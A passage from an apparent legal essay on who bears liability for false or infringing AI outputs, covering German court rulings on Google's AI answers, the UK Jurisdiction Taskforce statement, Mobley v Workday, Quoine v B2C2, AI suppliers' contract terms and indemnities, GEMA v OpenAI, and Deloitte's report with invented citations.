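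Google won on some points. PPC Land's *Google loses host privilege for AI Overviews on three grounds in Munich* explains that the publishers had to disprove the allegation that they worked with a particular debt collection agency, because the court did not consider it damaging enough to make Google prove it. The publishers failed to do so, and they also failed to get a ban on a sentence about unethical sales, which appeared in neither overview.

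### Other German courts

Four days after the Munich ruling, the Berlin court rejected a trademark infringement claim against Google by the owner of several perfume brands. Google's AI answers had named cheaper "scent twins" of the branded perfumes and linked to their sellers. SKW Schwarz's *KI Flash* (2026) reports that the court thought reasonable users would see the answers as a way of presenting search results, not as Google's own advertising. The answers broadly matched the ordinary results, and every statement had a supporting link.

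Grünecker's *AI Search Engines Before German Courts* (2026) finds the two courts' views markedly different and prefers Berlin's. It argues that search engines have always processed information automatically, so writing the result in sentences does not obviously make it the provider's own statement. It also warns that providers might respond by blocking too much. SKW Schwarz thinks the decisions can be reconciled, and this seems right. The Berlin court asked whether Google had used a trademark in its own commercial communication, a narrower question than whether Google had said something false about a company. The Berlin answers also stayed close to their sources, whereas the Munich overview included a made-up connection between businesses.

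A third court, the Aachen regional court, has since followed Munich in a decision of 24 September 2026 about Google's AI Mode, which answers searches in longer texts (Pfitzer, 2026, *Google haftet für den KI-Modus*). AI Mode had attributed another professor's criminal conviction to a senior doctor. He complained to Google on the day he found out and later sent a lawyer's letter, but Google declined to act. The court observed that Google could have found out that the statements were false by entering the doctor's objections into its own AI.

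That remark assumes that the AI would have corrected itself. This is less certain than the court implies, because a model can also repeat a mistake or agree with an unfounded complaint. But Google did not need the AI to make the correction, because somebody could have read the sources.

Both rulings against Google came from regional courts in urgent proceedings, and they do not bind other German courts. Vetrugno (2026), in *Who Speaks When the Algorithm Speaks?*, considers the falsehood in the Munich case ordinary but the theory of liability unusual, so a higher court may well want to review it. So (2026) reports in *Google pushes back against major Munich court ruling* that in June Google was preparing to appeal.

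### What an English court would probably ask

England has had no comparable ruling on AI Overviews, but the UK Jurisdiction Taskforce's legal statement deals with many of the same problems. The statement does not bind courts, and Mills & Reeve quote its caution that nobody should rely on it as relevant "to any particular circumstances". It may still influence judges, partly because of the taskforce's links to government and the judiciary. Fountain Court's *Jacob Turner co-authors UK Jurisdiction Taskforce Legal Statement on AI Harms* (2026) notes that the Ministry of Justice supports the taskforce's parent body and that Sir Geoffrey Vos, one of England's most senior judges, chairs the taskforce.

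For defamation, the taskforce asks who published the output. Its draft distinguished between primary publishers, who create a statement, and secondary publishers, who pass it on and have more protection. That distinction was hard to apply to text that no human had written. Mishcon de Reya's *AI and liability* (2026) explains that in the final version, the taskforce instead asks whether a party "participated in, or authorised" the publication. A party is more likely to have done so if it reviews the output before publication or deliberately uses AI to publish statements to the public in the course of its business.

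Google's overviews appear to fit the second description. Slaughter and May's *New statement on liability for AI harms* also regards automated journalism as a straightforward case, but expects other publishers to be harder to identify. A firm would be unwise to stop reviewing its AI outputs for fear that reviewing them makes it a publisher. A business that publishes AI text without looking at it may count as a publisher anyway, and would find it harder to show that it took care.

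### Why an employer pays for its staff but not for its software

According to Mishcon de Reya's account, the taskforce rejects making an employer vicariously liable for an AI system that does an employee's job, because AI has no legal personality. Vicarious liability makes one person pay for a wrong for which another person is liable, and an AI system cannot be liable for anything. The employer can still be vicariously liable for an employee who carelessly misuses the system.

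Oddly, this means that replacing an employee with software can leave an outsider worse off, even though the firm is doing the same work and making the same mistake. In the footbridge case, if a human engineer had invented the load test, the consultancy would be liable to the walker for the engineer's wrong, however carefully it had chosen and supervised her. If the drafting product invents the test and everyone at the consultancy takes reasonable care, no person has committed a wrong for which the consultancy could be liable. In practice the difference will often be small, because the walker can usually argue that somebody should have caught the error. It matters most where checking is difficult or where firms reasonably stop checking because the software is so rarely wrong.

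A non-delegable duty avoids the question of whose act an AI output is, because the duty stays with its holder even when someone or something else does the work. The taskforce's examples are an employer's duty to provide a safe system of work and a hospital's duty to treat patients safely. If an AI system causes harm that the duty was meant to prevent, the hospital is likely to be liable, even if it was not negligent in allowing its use. This helps explain why an NHS trust may have to compensate a patient for a defect in a tool it bought.

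Courts recognise these duties only in certain relationships. In *Woodland v Essex County Council* (2013), the UK Supreme Court held that an education authority could owe such a duty to a girl who suffered a brain injury in a school swimming lesson run by a contractor. She was vulnerable and in the school's care, and she had no say in who taught her. The walker has no such relationship with the consultancy, so the rule would probably not help her.

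*Woodland* is also difficult to apply to AI because the court's test required the contractor to have been negligent in doing the job, and software cannot be negligent in the ordinary sense. A judge could ask whether a human who made the same mistake would have been negligent, or could look for carelessness by the supplier. Under the first approach, the patient would have the same protection whether a doctor or a machine misread her scan. The second could leave her without compensation if the supplier had tested the machine properly. The taskforce's conclusion makes more sense under the first approach.

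### Proving negligence along the chain

Where no such duty exists, an outsider usually has to prove that a particular party was careless. Whether a developer owes her a duty of care depends largely on how closely the harm follows from what it built and knew. The taskforce's doubts about claims against developers of general-purpose models concern unforeseeable harm, so they leave considerable room for claims about foreseeable harm. A company that sells a model specifically for reading X-rays can expect an error to injure a patient it will never meet, so a claim against it is easier to make than one against the developer of the model behind the footbridge draft.

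English courts normally ask whether the harm would have happened but for the defendant's breach. A claimant can lose on this test when several parties were careless. Suppose a council will keep a bridge open if at least two of three independent engineering reports approve it. Three consultancies each carelessly deliver an approving report containing an invented load test, and the bridge collapses under a walker. No single report was enough to keep the bridge open, but each firm can truthfully say that the council would have kept it open without its report, because the other two were enough. The walker might therefore lose against all three.

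According to Mishcon de Reya, the taskforce added a way to establish causation to its final statement. If several parties breached their duties and contributed to a single harm, but no one contribution was necessary or sufficient for it, the claimant may only have to show that a party "materially contributed to the damage". English courts already apply this test in some industrial disease and medical cases, and the Supreme Court recently endorsed it as a more general principle. The taskforce sees no reason in principle why it should not extend to AI. The test addresses the problem of many hands but does not resolve a true responsibility gap, because it would not help an outsider who cannot show that anybody was careless.

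The claimant's own conduct can also reduce her damages. The taskforce gives the example of someone who asks an AI for a driving route and follows it despite knowing that it leads through serious hazards that another route would avoid. A court would probably reduce that person's damages for contributory negligence. It might also reduce the damages of a council that had seen planks missing and kept the bridge open because a report approved it.

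Professionals are held to the standard of a competent member of their profession, both when they use AI and when they don't. The taskforce warns that they could be liable for failing to use AI where a competent colleague would have used it. For example, if engineers routinely ran inspection photographs through software that finds cracks people miss, an engineer who relied only on her eyes might have to explain why. The warning will matter more as such tools improve. Mishcon de Reya expects guidance from professional bodies, such as the Royal Institution of Chartered Surveyors, to influence what courts regard as competent. This gives a profession some power to decide, before any court ruling, what its members must check.

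### A vendor that does the employer's job

In the cases so far, the organisation that deployed the AI also had to defend it. *Mobley v. Workday*, in a federal court in California, concerns a vendor that supplies software to employers. Derek Mobley applied for more than a hundred jobs with employers that used Workday's software to handle applications, and none hired him. One rejection arrived at 1:50 a.m., less than an hour after he applied. Mobley, who is Black and over 40 and has anxiety and depression, sued Workday for discrimination.

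American laws against discrimination in hiring mainly apply to employers, and Workday was not Mobley's prospective employer. But those laws also cover an employer's agents, and in July 2024 the judge, Rita Lin, allowed Mobley to pursue the argument that Workday was an agent. If employers had handed over to Workday their traditional job of rejecting some candidates and advancing others, as Mobley alleged, Workday could be directly liable for how its software did that job. Lin contrasted this with a spreadsheet that merely sorts candidates as the employer instructs. She dismissed the claims that Workday was an employment agency and that it had discriminated on purpose.

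The "agent" in this argument is Workday, a company that can pay damages, so the court did not have to decide whether software can be an agent. That makes *Mobley* easier to reconcile with the taskforce's view of legal personality. The argument also differs from New York City's law on hiring tools, which places duties on employers and employment agencies but not on software vendors. If Mobley's argument succeeds, vendors that hide how their tools work will no longer be able to leave employers solely liable for the results, though the employers may still be liable too.

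In May 2025 Lin gave preliminary approval for the age discrimination claim to proceed as a nationwide collective action, open to applicants aged 40 and over. The group could be very large, because Workday had told the court that its tools were involved in rejecting 1.1 billion applications over the period in question. Workday denies that its software discriminates and says its customers make the hiring decisions. The 2024 and 2025 rulings settled what Mobley may try to prove, but did not test either of Workday's points.

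The reasoning does not easily apply to the vendor of the consultancy's drafting product. That vendor supplied a writing tool and was not asked to decide whether the bridge was safe. There is also no general rule that makes a firm liable to outsiders whenever someone delegates a task to it. Mobley could use the argument because the discrimination statutes mention agents.

### When two programs make a contract

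An AI output can also be an act, such as accepting an offer. The leading case on automated deals is *Quoine v B2C2*, which the Singapore Court of Appeal decided in 2020. B2C2, a trading firm, used a program to buy and sell on Quoine's cryptocurrency exchange. In April 2017, a failure in Quoine's systems left the exchange with very few orders. B2C2's program fell back on an emergency price its programmer had set in advance, ten bitcoin for one ether, which was about 250 times the market rate. The exchange's software, which was automatically closing the positions of customers who had borrowed to trade, accepted. Quoine cancelled the trades the next day, and B2C2 sued for breach of contract.

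Nobody disputed that the programs could make contracts for the people behind them. Quoine argued that these contracts were void because one side had made a fundamental mistake and the other knew it. A program doesn't know anything, so the court had to decide whose knowledge counted. The majority chose B2C2's programmer and considered what he had known from when he wrote the program until the trades. He had chosen the emergency price to protect his firm, not to profit from somebody's mistake, so the contracts stood. Lord Mance, a retired UK Supreme Court judge, dissented. He would have asked whether a reasonable trader who learned of these trades would have realised at once that something had gone badly wrong.

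The majority's approach works for a deterministic program, which always does the same thing in the same circumstances, because a programmer has in some sense already made the decision. It is hard to apply to a language model that negotiates a price, because the developer's engineers never thought about the deal and the user may only have told the model to get good value. Lord Mance's question is easier to answer here because it doesn't require finding anyone who had the price in mind.

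The UNCITRAL Model Law on Automated Contracting (2024) offers legislators another solution. It is a template from the United Nations body for international trade law and has no force until a country enacts it. It lets the parties agree on how to attribute an automated system's actions. If they haven't agreed, an action is attributed to the person who uses the system to carry it out, and an unexpected outcome alone does not change this. But if the user could not reasonably have expected the action, and the other party knew or should have known that the user did not expect it, the other party cannot rely on it.

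Suppose the consultancy lets an AI agent order sandbags for a load test, and the agent agrees to pay £450 for bags that normally cost £400. The consultancy has to pay, because the supplier has no reason to suspect a mistake. If the agent instead agrees to pay £40,000, a supplier that realises there has been a mistake cannot hold the consultancy to the price. This seems a sensible way to divide the risk, because the firm that benefits from automation bears its ordinary mistakes, but suppliers cannot exploit absurd ones.

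### Should an AI agent count as its user's agent?

The security expert Bruce Schneier and the data scientist Nathan Sanders would go further and treat an AI agent as the legal agent of whoever deploys it. In ordinary agency law, a purchasing manager's agreements bind her company if she acts within her authority or the company has led others to think she does. Applied to AI, this would let outsiders hold the deploying organisation responsible without investigating how the system works or who trained it. *Moffatt* comes close to this, although the tribunal reached its result by treating the chatbot as part of a website.

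The legal scholar Chris Reed points out that liability for agents and machines often depends on foreseeability, so the proposal is a less complete answer than it sounds. Even a human agent does not make her principal liable for everything. If the purchasing manager borrows the company van for a private trip and hits a cyclist, the company may well not be liable. When a machine injures someone, a court applying negligence law asks whether its owner could have foreseen that kind of harm and guarded against it. So even if everyone agreed to call an AI system an agent, lawyers would still argue about foreseeability when it did something nobody expected.

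The proposal works best for statements and contracts, where an outsider deals with the system at a company's invitation and it is fair to hold the company to promises she reasonably believed it was making. It covers accidents less completely, because an injured pedestrian never dealt with the AI and so cannot claim to have relied on its apparent authority. She needs a rule that makes the deployer liable if it should have foreseen this kind of harm, or one that makes it liable regardless. Some legislatures have begun to bar defendants from arguing that an AI acted autonomously.

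The purchasing manager and the software also differ in whether the company can recover its loss from them. If a company has to honour a deal she was not authorised to make, it can, at least in theory, claim its loss from her. It cannot claim anything from an AI agent, which has no assets and no legal duties, so it has to turn to the supplier. What it can recover from the supplier depends mostly on the terms it accepted when it signed up.

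## How AI suppliers' standard terms divide the risk

A small software company that wants to build a product on a leading AI model usually accepts the developer's standard terms without negotiating, sometimes without noticing it has done so. Anthropic's *Commercial Terms of Service*, for example, bind a business when it agrees to them online or first uses the service, whichever comes first. Suppose the tool vendor in the footbridge case got its model on these terms, and the model then invented the load test. What the vendor can recover from Anthropic depends on a few clauses, most of which have close equivalents in other suppliers' terms.

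### No promise of accuracy

Anthropic supplies outputs "as is" and does not promise that they are accurate, complete or free of errors. Because there is no such promise to breach, most contract claims about false outputs fail, however serious the error or large the loss.

OpenAI promised slightly more in the May 2025 version of its business agreement, warranting that its services would match their documentation "in all material respects". That would help a customer whose software could not connect to the model as the manual described. It would do little for a customer who received a false answer, because OpenAI refused in the next clause to promise accuracy, and a model that sometimes makes things up can still match documentation that warns that this can happen.

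Google warns more bluntly that the AI in its Workspace office software "may provide inaccurate or offensive Generated Output", according to terms quoted in Synthedia's *Google Adds Broad Generative AI Indemnity*. Google adds that it did not design the outputs to meet the customer's legal or regulatory obligations, which seem to include an engineer's obligations over a public footbridge.

Tool vendors protect themselves in the same way. IPsoft, which sells AI features as part of a cloud service, says their outputs are not "tested, verified, endorsed or guaranteed to be accurate". The consultancy may therefore get no promise of accuracy from its vendor, which may get none from the developer.

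### The customer's duty to check

OpenAI's 2025 agreement made the customer "solely responsible for all use of the Outputs". Anthropic makes the customer responsible for deciding, before it uses or shares outputs, whether they suit its purpose and whether a human should review them. Anthropic's customers must also tell their own users not to rely on factual statements in outputs without checking them independently.

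In the footbridge case, then, the vendor has to warn the consultancy, but the consultancy probably won't pass the warnings on to the council. It has sold the council an engineering report, and no client would pay much for a report that came with advice to check every fact in it.

If the vendor complained about the load test, Anthropic could answer that the vendor had accepted responsibility for evaluating outputs. The warning also matters in disputes that don't involve Anthropic, because a consultancy that has received it can hardly tell the walker that it had no reason to expect a false sentence. But the same wording shows that the developer also expected false sentences. OpenAI's warnings helped it in *Walters*, but a warning may help a developer less against somebody who never saw it.

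Checking is harder when the output is an action. An engineer can read a draft before she sends it, but to review an AI agent's purchase beforehand she has to make the agent stop and ask, which loses some of the time it was meant to save. OpenAI's *Service terms* (2026), updated on 13 November, cover agents that act for a user, including a product called dots. Under these terms the user is responsible for "actions they take and content they share", for any purchases they make, and for oversight that suits the task and its possible consequences. If an agent agrees to pay £40,000 for sandbags, the consultancy may be able to escape the deal with the seller, but it will struggle to pass any loss on to OpenAI.

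### Excluded losses and the cap

If the disclaimer does not defeat a claim, other clauses limit how much the customer can recover. Anthropic excludes indirect and consequential losses, including lost profits, contracts, revenue and goodwill, even if it could foresee them. It caps its liability for other losses at the fees the customer paid over the previous twelve months, whether the customer sues for breach of contract or for negligence.

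Suppose the vendor has copied this wording into its own contract with the consultancy, and the council reacts to the accident by cancelling a three-year inspection contract and demanding a new report free of charge. The cost of redoing the report is probably a direct loss, so the consultancy could claim it, up to the cap, if it could show that the vendor broke a contractual promise. The vendor's terms exclude the loss of the inspection contract. The compensation that the consultancy owes the walker is harder to classify. One lawyer could call it the natural result of a false safety report, and another could say that it arose only because of what the council did with the report. With a cap of one year's subscription, the consultancy may recover too little to justify arguing the point.

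OpenAI's 2025 agreement had a similar exclusion and the same twelve-month cap, but neither protected a party guilty of gross negligence or wilful misconduct. Anthropic's terms contain no such exception, although both companies' limits apply only as far as the law allows. OpenAI has since replaced that agreement, but the version dated 1 January 2026 keeps the exclusion and the cap, according to ConductAtlas' *OpenAI Business Terms*, a page that tracks the document.

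Both companies' caps are mutual, so they limit the customer's liability as well as the developer's. This protection is worth less to the customer, because a false output is far more likely to cost the customer a large sum than to cost the developer one. The developer's main risk is claims by outsiders, and the terms may protect it against those better than a cap would.

### When the customer pays the supplier's bill

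These contracts don't stop the walker from suing the developer, but an indemnity can require the customer to pay for the developer's defence and any damages a court awards.

Under OpenAI's 2025 agreement, the customer had to cover outsiders' claims related to applications it had built on the service, to its content, or to any use that broke the agreement. "Content" included outputs as well as inputs, so a claim over the footbridge draft would have been covered both because the draft was an output and because the vendor's application produced it. The cap on liability did not apply to indemnities. If the vendor paid OpenAI £20,000 a year, OpenAI would normally have owed it no more than that amount for a bad output, while the vendor might have owed OpenAI the whole of a £400,000 award to the walker.

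Anthropic asks less of its customers, who must cover claims related to their own inputs and data, or to any use that breaks its usage policy and a few other rules, but not claims about outputs as such. However, "related to" is loose enough that Anthropic could argue that a claim about the invented load test is related to the inspection notes, which mentioned a planned test.

### The public terms of 86 tools

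Lilian Edwards and colleagues ran a small pilot survey of such terms between January and March 2023, just after ChatGPT's release. They found that suppliers presented themselves as neutral platforms, like search engines or social networks, even though the suppliers' own systems generated the content.

*The Terms and Conditions of Generative AI* (Newman and Sawicki, 2026) covers far more products. Newman and Sawicki combined a venture capital firm's list of the fifty most visited generative AI websites with a law firm's list of products its clients wanted to follow. Research assistants downloaded the public terms between January and May 2025. At least two of them read each set, and Newman and Sawicki settled any disagreements. After some exclusions, they had terms for 86 tools.

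| Term | Tools out of 86 | Share |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Supplier excludes or limits warranties | 84 | 98% |
| Supplier rules out certain kinds of damages | 83 | 97% |
| Only the supplier may change the terms | 76 | 88% |
| User must indemnify the supplier | 75 | 87% |
| User gives up negligence claims | 73 | 85% |
| Terms fix or cap damages | 72 | 84% |
| Terms cancel any earlier promises | 58 | 67% |
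| Disputes go to arbitration | 47 | 55% |
| Supplier indemnifies the user for infringing outputs | 2 | 2% |

The caps on damages are low. Of the 72 tools that have one, 41 combine a fixed sum with the fees the user has paid. Adobe Firefly, an image generator, for example, limits damages to $100 or three months' fees, whichever is greater. Another 24 use the fees alone, so the cap is zero for a free product. Seven use only a fixed sum, from $50 to $500. Newman and Sawicki estimate that a user bound only by the terms most of the tools share could probably recover no more than $100, and would have given up any claim for negligence.

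The negligence figure of 73 suppliers covers clauses of very different strength. Some suppliers disclaim all liability for anything that results from using the tool. Others, such as Anthropic in its terms for Claude, only tell people that they use it at their own risk. A court might well treat the second kind as a warning rather than a waiver, so fewer than 73 suppliers may be protected from negligence claims. Newman and Sawicki think it is unclear whether courts will enforce even the broadest clauses.

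Clauses that cancel earlier promises are easy to overlook. If a salesman promises that a tool never invents references, but a clause in the written contract makes that contract the whole agreement, an American court will generally not let the customer sue for breach of the salesman's promise.

The indemnities that users give are often very wide. Sixty of the 75 apply to claims arising from use of the service in general, and only ten mention AI outputs by name. The general wording matters more. If the journalist in *Walters* had used a tool with a general indemnity, the supplier could have argued that he owed it the cost of its defence, even though he had only asked a question and had not believed the answer.

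Some of the terms in the study are less favourable to suppliers. Compulsory arbitration is less common than in an earlier survey of online terms in other industries, where 66% required it, and 28 of the 47 arbitration clauses let the parties take intellectual property disputes to court. Microsoft Copilot's terms include this exception and apply the law of an American user's home state, whereas most suppliers choose the law of their own home state. Some suppliers also seem not to have read their own terms closely. Janitor AI's terms refer to the courts of Netherlands County, California, which does not exist, and Newman and Sawicki suspect that an AI tool may have written the clause.

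All these figures are counts of tools, so a small photo editor counts as much as ChatGPT. Newman and Sawicki also left out products that do not depend mainly on public terms, including business offerings from IBM and SAP, as well as cloud services such as Microsoft's Azure AI. Their results therefore show the terms an individual or small firm accepts when signing up on a website, which will differ from the contract of a bank that buys AI for 50,000 employees.

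### Terms for business customers

There is less evidence about business contracts. The law firm Bristows compared the terms of ten providers, apparently in January 2025. Five offered to protect customers against copyright claims over outputs, and four offered an indemnity for use of the model itself. Nine required customers to comply with the law, but none promised to do so itself. That may be changing, since Anthropic's current terms require both sides to obey the laws that apply to them.

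Mack's *Navigating AI Vendor Contracts and the Future of Law* compares a sample of AI vendors' contracts with contracts for ordinary online software, using data from TermScout, a company that rates how fair technology contracts are.

| Share of contracts in which the vendor ... | AI vendors | Ordinary online software |
| --- | --- | --- |
| caps its own liability | 88% | 81% |
| caps the customer's liability | 38% | 44% |
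| warrants that the product will match its documentation | 17% | 42% |
| promises to comply with all applicable laws | 17% | 36% |

Mack also reports that 33% of the AI vendors indemnified customers against intellectual property claims. She doesn't give the number of AI contracts or the period they come from, so small differences in the table may mean nothing. The difference in liability caps is small, and AI vendors seem to have inherited the cap from the software industry, which had used it for decades. The difference in warranties is much larger, which suggests that AI suppliers stand out for their reluctance to promise that their products will work as described.

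The three sources report different rates of indemnity, and most of the difference probably comes from who the customers are. Two of 86 tools protect users against claims over infringing outputs, compared with half of Bristows' providers and, if her figure includes outputs, a third of Mack's. OpenAI won favourable headlines in 2023 by promising to pay its customers' copyright costs. As Newman and Sawicki point out, this promise, called Copyright Shield, covered only business customers and developers who build on its models, which left out most people who use ChatGPT.

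### Copyright cover for paying customers

According to Mondaq's *Anthropic Joins the Party, Offers Copyright Shield to Enterprise AI Customers*, Microsoft, Google, OpenAI, Adobe, IBM, Shutterstock and Anthropic were all offering some protection of this kind by the end of 2023, though generally not to users of free versions.

The cover begins when an outsider makes a claim against the customer. Suppose the consultancy illustrates a brochure with a drawing from an image generator, and an artist sues because the drawing closely resembles hers. If the consultancy has a suitable contract, the supplier takes over the case, chooses the lawyers, and pays any damages or settlement it has approved. Anthropic covers claims about the data it used for training as well as claims about outputs. Google Cloud describes its protection as two indemnities, one for each. These promises can be worth a great deal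 because the caps in Anthropic's terms and OpenAI's 2025 agreement don't apply to them.

Whether a supplier covers a customer's outputs may depend on which product the customer uses and whether they pay for it. OpenAI's current terms cover outputs for customers who build on its models and those who use ChatGPT Enterprise or its versions for education and healthcare. The terms do not list ChatGPT Business as a covered product, and they exclude test versions and a feature that creates synthetic voices. Anthropic covers only paid use. So does Google, which does not count free credits as payment, according to the wording in Law Insider's *Generated Output Clause Samples*. Google Cloud (2026) also lists the services it covers, which in April included finished versions of its Gemini text models and its Imagen and Veo models for images and video.

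The protection also depends on how the customer behaves. OpenAI will not pay if the customer knew, or should have known, that the output was likely to infringe, or if it switched off or ignored OpenAI's filters and citation features. Microsoft requires customers to use the filters built into its products. Google withdraws its protection if a customer keeps using an output after the rights holder complains. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all exclude trademark claims that arise from using an output in trade, so a consultancy that uses a generated logo very like a rival's would have to meet any resulting trademark claim itself.

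These conditions are mostly reasonable, because a customer who asks for a copy of a famous cartoon character with the filters off has caused the problem. The condition about changes to the output is more of a problem. OpenAI's indemnity does not apply where the output "was modified, transformed, or used in combination with" other companies' products. Read literally, this means the consultancy would lose its cover if it corrected one sentence of a draft or pasted the draft into another company's word processor. Yet OpenAI expects customers to check outputs for accuracy, and a firm that does this properly will often have to change them.

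A court might read the exclusion more narrowly, but Anthropic's wording avoids the difficulty by excluding claims only "to the extent" that they arise from the customer's changes. If a draft contains a paragraph from someone else's textbook and the consultancy edits a different paragraph, Anthropic still has to pay.

The protection also may not reach every organisation in the supply chain. Anthropic's indemnity covers its customer, which in the footbridge case is the tool vendor. It does not mention the vendor's own customers, so the consultancy needs a separate promise from the vendor. Some vendors refuse to give one. IPsoft, for instance, expressly excludes claims about infringing outputs from those it will cover. The consultancy may therefore have no right to benefit from a copyright commitment that the developer has publicised.

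### Who infringes when an output is a copy?

An indemnity shifts the cost of infringement, but a court first has to decide who infringed. The Munich regional court considered that question in *GEMA v. OpenAI* in November 2025. GEMA collects royalties for songwriters in Germany. The case concerned the lyrics of nine German songs, which ChatGPT reproduced largely word for word in response to simple prompts.

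The court rejected OpenAI's argument that the users who typed the prompts were responsible for the outputs. It reasoned that OpenAI had chosen the training data, designed and operated the models, and was responsible for the models memorising the lyrics. It also found that such simple prompts did not determine what the outputs contained. The court held that OpenAI had infringed copyright both by having the lyrics in its models and by reproducing them in answers. The judgment was open to appeal.

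American courts may approach the problem differently. Newman and Sawicki describe a rule from 1990s cases about internet providers, which they illustrate with photocopiers. A shop that lets customers use its photocopier does not directly infringe copyright if one of them copies a book, but a shop whose staff make the copy does. Generative AI fits neither description well. A user who asks for the words of a particular song has chosen what to copy, but when a user asks for a cheerful birthday song and gets one that someone else owns, neither the user nor any engineer at the developer chose that song. The Munich court held OpenAI responsible even though the users had asked for particular songs, so it would presumably hold it responsible for the birthday song too.

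The ruling does not protect a firm that goes on to use the copy. If the consultancy printed the lyrics in its brochure, it would be making and distributing its own copies, and GEMA could pursue it for that. A supplier's copyright indemnity is most useful in this situation.

An ordinary user's contract may reverse the effect of a ruling like the Munich one. Of the 72 tools whose terms require promises from users, half require a promise not to infringe anyone's rights by using the service. The user cannot know whether she is keeping this promise, because she can't see what the model has memorised. If a court then holds the supplier liable, the supplier can demand the money from her. In the United States, a court can award up to $30,000 per work even if the infringement was not deliberate. Newman and Sawicki calculate that a jury could award $300,000 against a supplier over ten outputs, and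 the supplier could pass the full amount on to the user who requested them.

### Why suppliers cover infringement but not accuracy

A developer will pay an unlimited sum if its model copies a drawing but almost nothing if its model invents a load test, most likely because it has more control over copying. It decides what goes into the training data, and it can build a filter that compares outputs with known works. It has less control over whether a false sentence does any harm, because that depends mostly on what the customer does with it; the same invented load test would be harmless in a short story.

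Suppliers also have their own reasons to fight copyright claims. If an artist won a badly defended case against a small consultancy, other artists could cite it against every customer of the same model, and eventually against the developer. The developer therefore benefits from paying for the defence if it can choose the lawyers. A dispute over whether one bridge report was accurate sets no such precedent. Offering protection also helps suppliers attract customers. Fear of copyright claims was one reason companies were reluctant to use generative AI in 2023, and once one large supplier had offered protection, the others had to match it. False outputs worried companies too, but they were so common that a promise to pay for them would have been very expensive.

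According to Mack, vendors argue that a rigid warranty is hard to enforce because AI works by probabilities. This is a good reason not to promise that every output will be true, but a weaker reason to promise nothing, because error rates are much easier to predict than individual errors. A supplier could promise that no more than one citation in 200 would be false on an agreed set of test questions, and customers could run the test themselves. Mack suggests warranties tied to measures of performance, under which the supplier would retrain the model or give a partial refund if it fell short. Such a promise would not have compensated the walker for the leg injury, but the consultancy could have used it to judge how much checking its drafts needed.

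A stronger argument for disclaimers and caps is that a developer selling one model for every purpose cannot easily match the price of cover to the risk of each use. Suppose that one in every 100,000 documents written with a model causes a loss of £200,000. Full cover would then cost the developer £2 a document on average. An engineering firm would pay that for a safety report, but people writing birthday messages would not. If the developer charged everyone the same, they would leave, the average document would become riskier, and the price would have to rise again. The consultancy knows which of its reports are about bridges, so it can charge for the risk or buy insurance against it.

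This defence of the disclaimer is much stronger for the developer than for a tool vendor that uses the same one. A company that sells a drafting product only to engineers knows roughly what its customers write and what losses an error might cause them, and it could test the product on that kind of document.

### The case for voiding some of the terms

Newman and Sawicki accept that indemnities make sense between companies that negotiate. A bookshop cannot check every novel for plagiarism, so it asks the publisher to indemnify it, and the publisher asks the same of the author. They also concede that it might be unfair to make a supplier pay when a user has deliberately got round its safeguards. They object to indemnities from ordinary users, whom they call "copyright crumple zones", after Elish's phrase. Such a user has not read the terms, does not know she has promised anything, and may have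 no way to avoid an infringing output.

They doubt that clearer notices or an extra box to tick would help. In one study they cite, only 0.2% of internet users opened the terms. They therefore want legislators to void the broad indemnities and other one-sided terms, such as very low caps. (Some countries' laws against unfair terms may already do this.) They would also penalise suppliers who keep using void terms, because a void clause can still discourage people who think it is binding. Since 1872, California has refused to enforce clauses that stop employees from joining a competitor, but employers have kept putting them in contracts.

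Newman and Sawicki agree, up to a point, that no sensible supplier will bankrupt its own customers. But they note that the American record industry sued individual music fans in the 2000s, and won $1.92 million from one of them over 24 songs. They add that if copyright claims bankrupt a small AI company, the trustee who takes over has a duty to collect whatever the company is owed, and might have to pursue its former users. This is plausible but so far hypothetical. They give no example of an AI supplier or a trustee enforcing such an indemnity against an ordinary user.

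Newman and Sawicki also argue that the terms matter even if nobody enforces them. If users give up their claims or take them to private arbitration, courts get fewer chances to decide who should answer for AI outputs, and legislators see fewer public rulings that might prompt them to act. Newman and Sawicki add that internet companies accepted a compromise with copyright owners in the 1990s because they feared being liable themselves. AI suppliers that can pass the risk to millions of scattered users have less reason to negotiate.

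The case against these terms is strongest for indemnities given by individuals. The supplier can reduce the risk of copying and the user mostly cannot, yet the clause makes the user bear the cost. The case is weaker for a liability cap in a contract with a business. If legislators made caps void, a developer would have to charge every customer for the risks of the most dangerous uses, or refuse to supply its product for those uses. A consultancy might reasonably prefer a cheap tool with a low cap, provided it knows it bears the risk and takes this into account in what it promises the council.

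## When AI-written work is sold to a client

The footbridge report carries the consultancy's name, and the council has no promise from any AI supplier. If the report is wrong, the council's possible claims depend on what the consultancy agreed to deliver. A contract for work product normally describes the finished work, or the care the firm will take over it, and leaves the firm to choose its tools. A false load test makes the report equally bad whether an engineer made up the test, copied it from the wrong file or accepted it from a drafting product.

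Morgan Lewis' *AI Deliverables and Liability*, an article by technology lawyers, describes how clients and service firms usually argue about liability for AI-generated work. Clients point out that the service firm chose to use AI, picked the model and is best placed to test the output. On this view, a security hole left by an AI coding tool is no different from a programmer's mistake. Service firms reply that AI outputs are probabilistic and depend heavily on what the client supplies, and that open-ended liability is out of proportion to the fee.

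The first reply is weak, because a firm does not have to deliver whatever the model produces. The second is stronger, because a firm can do little about false information that only the client could have corrected. The third is a reason to cap the firm's liability, but not to remove it.

Whether the firm broke its contract also depends on what it promised. If the consultancy promised a report that met a specification requiring an accurate record of tests, one false sentence breaks that promise, however careful everyone was. If it promised only reasonable care, as professional firms often do, it may have kept its promise in the revised footbridge story, where the engineer was careful. The type of promise usually makes little difference for false citations, because a firm taking reasonable care would look them up.

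### Deloitte's report for the Australian government

In December 2024, Australia's Department of Employment and Workplace Relations hired Deloitte Australia to review the system behind automated penalties for welfare recipients, including whether the software's code matched the law. According to CFO Dive, the contract was originally worth about A$440,000. The department published Deloitte's final report, dated 4 July 2025, on its website.

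Newsday (2025) reported that Chris Rudge, who researches health and welfare law at Sydney University, found up to 20 errors in the 237 pages. The first he noticed was a book attributed to Lisa Burton Crawford, a law professor at the same university. He concluded that it was either an AI's invention or "the world's best kept secret", because he had never heard of it.

Rudge alerted the media, and on 22 August a journalist from the Australian Financial Review sent the Department of Employment and Workplace Relations a list of problems, which the department later released. The list included two books that Crawford never wrote, one of them cited on five pages, and a journal article that did not seem to exist. Another article was real but cited under the wrong title. Deloitte had used it to support a point about software architecture, although it argued against placing excessive conditions on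 welfare.

Rudge thought the worst error was in the summary of a court case, where Deloitte quoted words the judge had never written. The department had commissioned what amounted to an audit of its own compliance with the law, so a false account of the law undermined the main purpose of the work.

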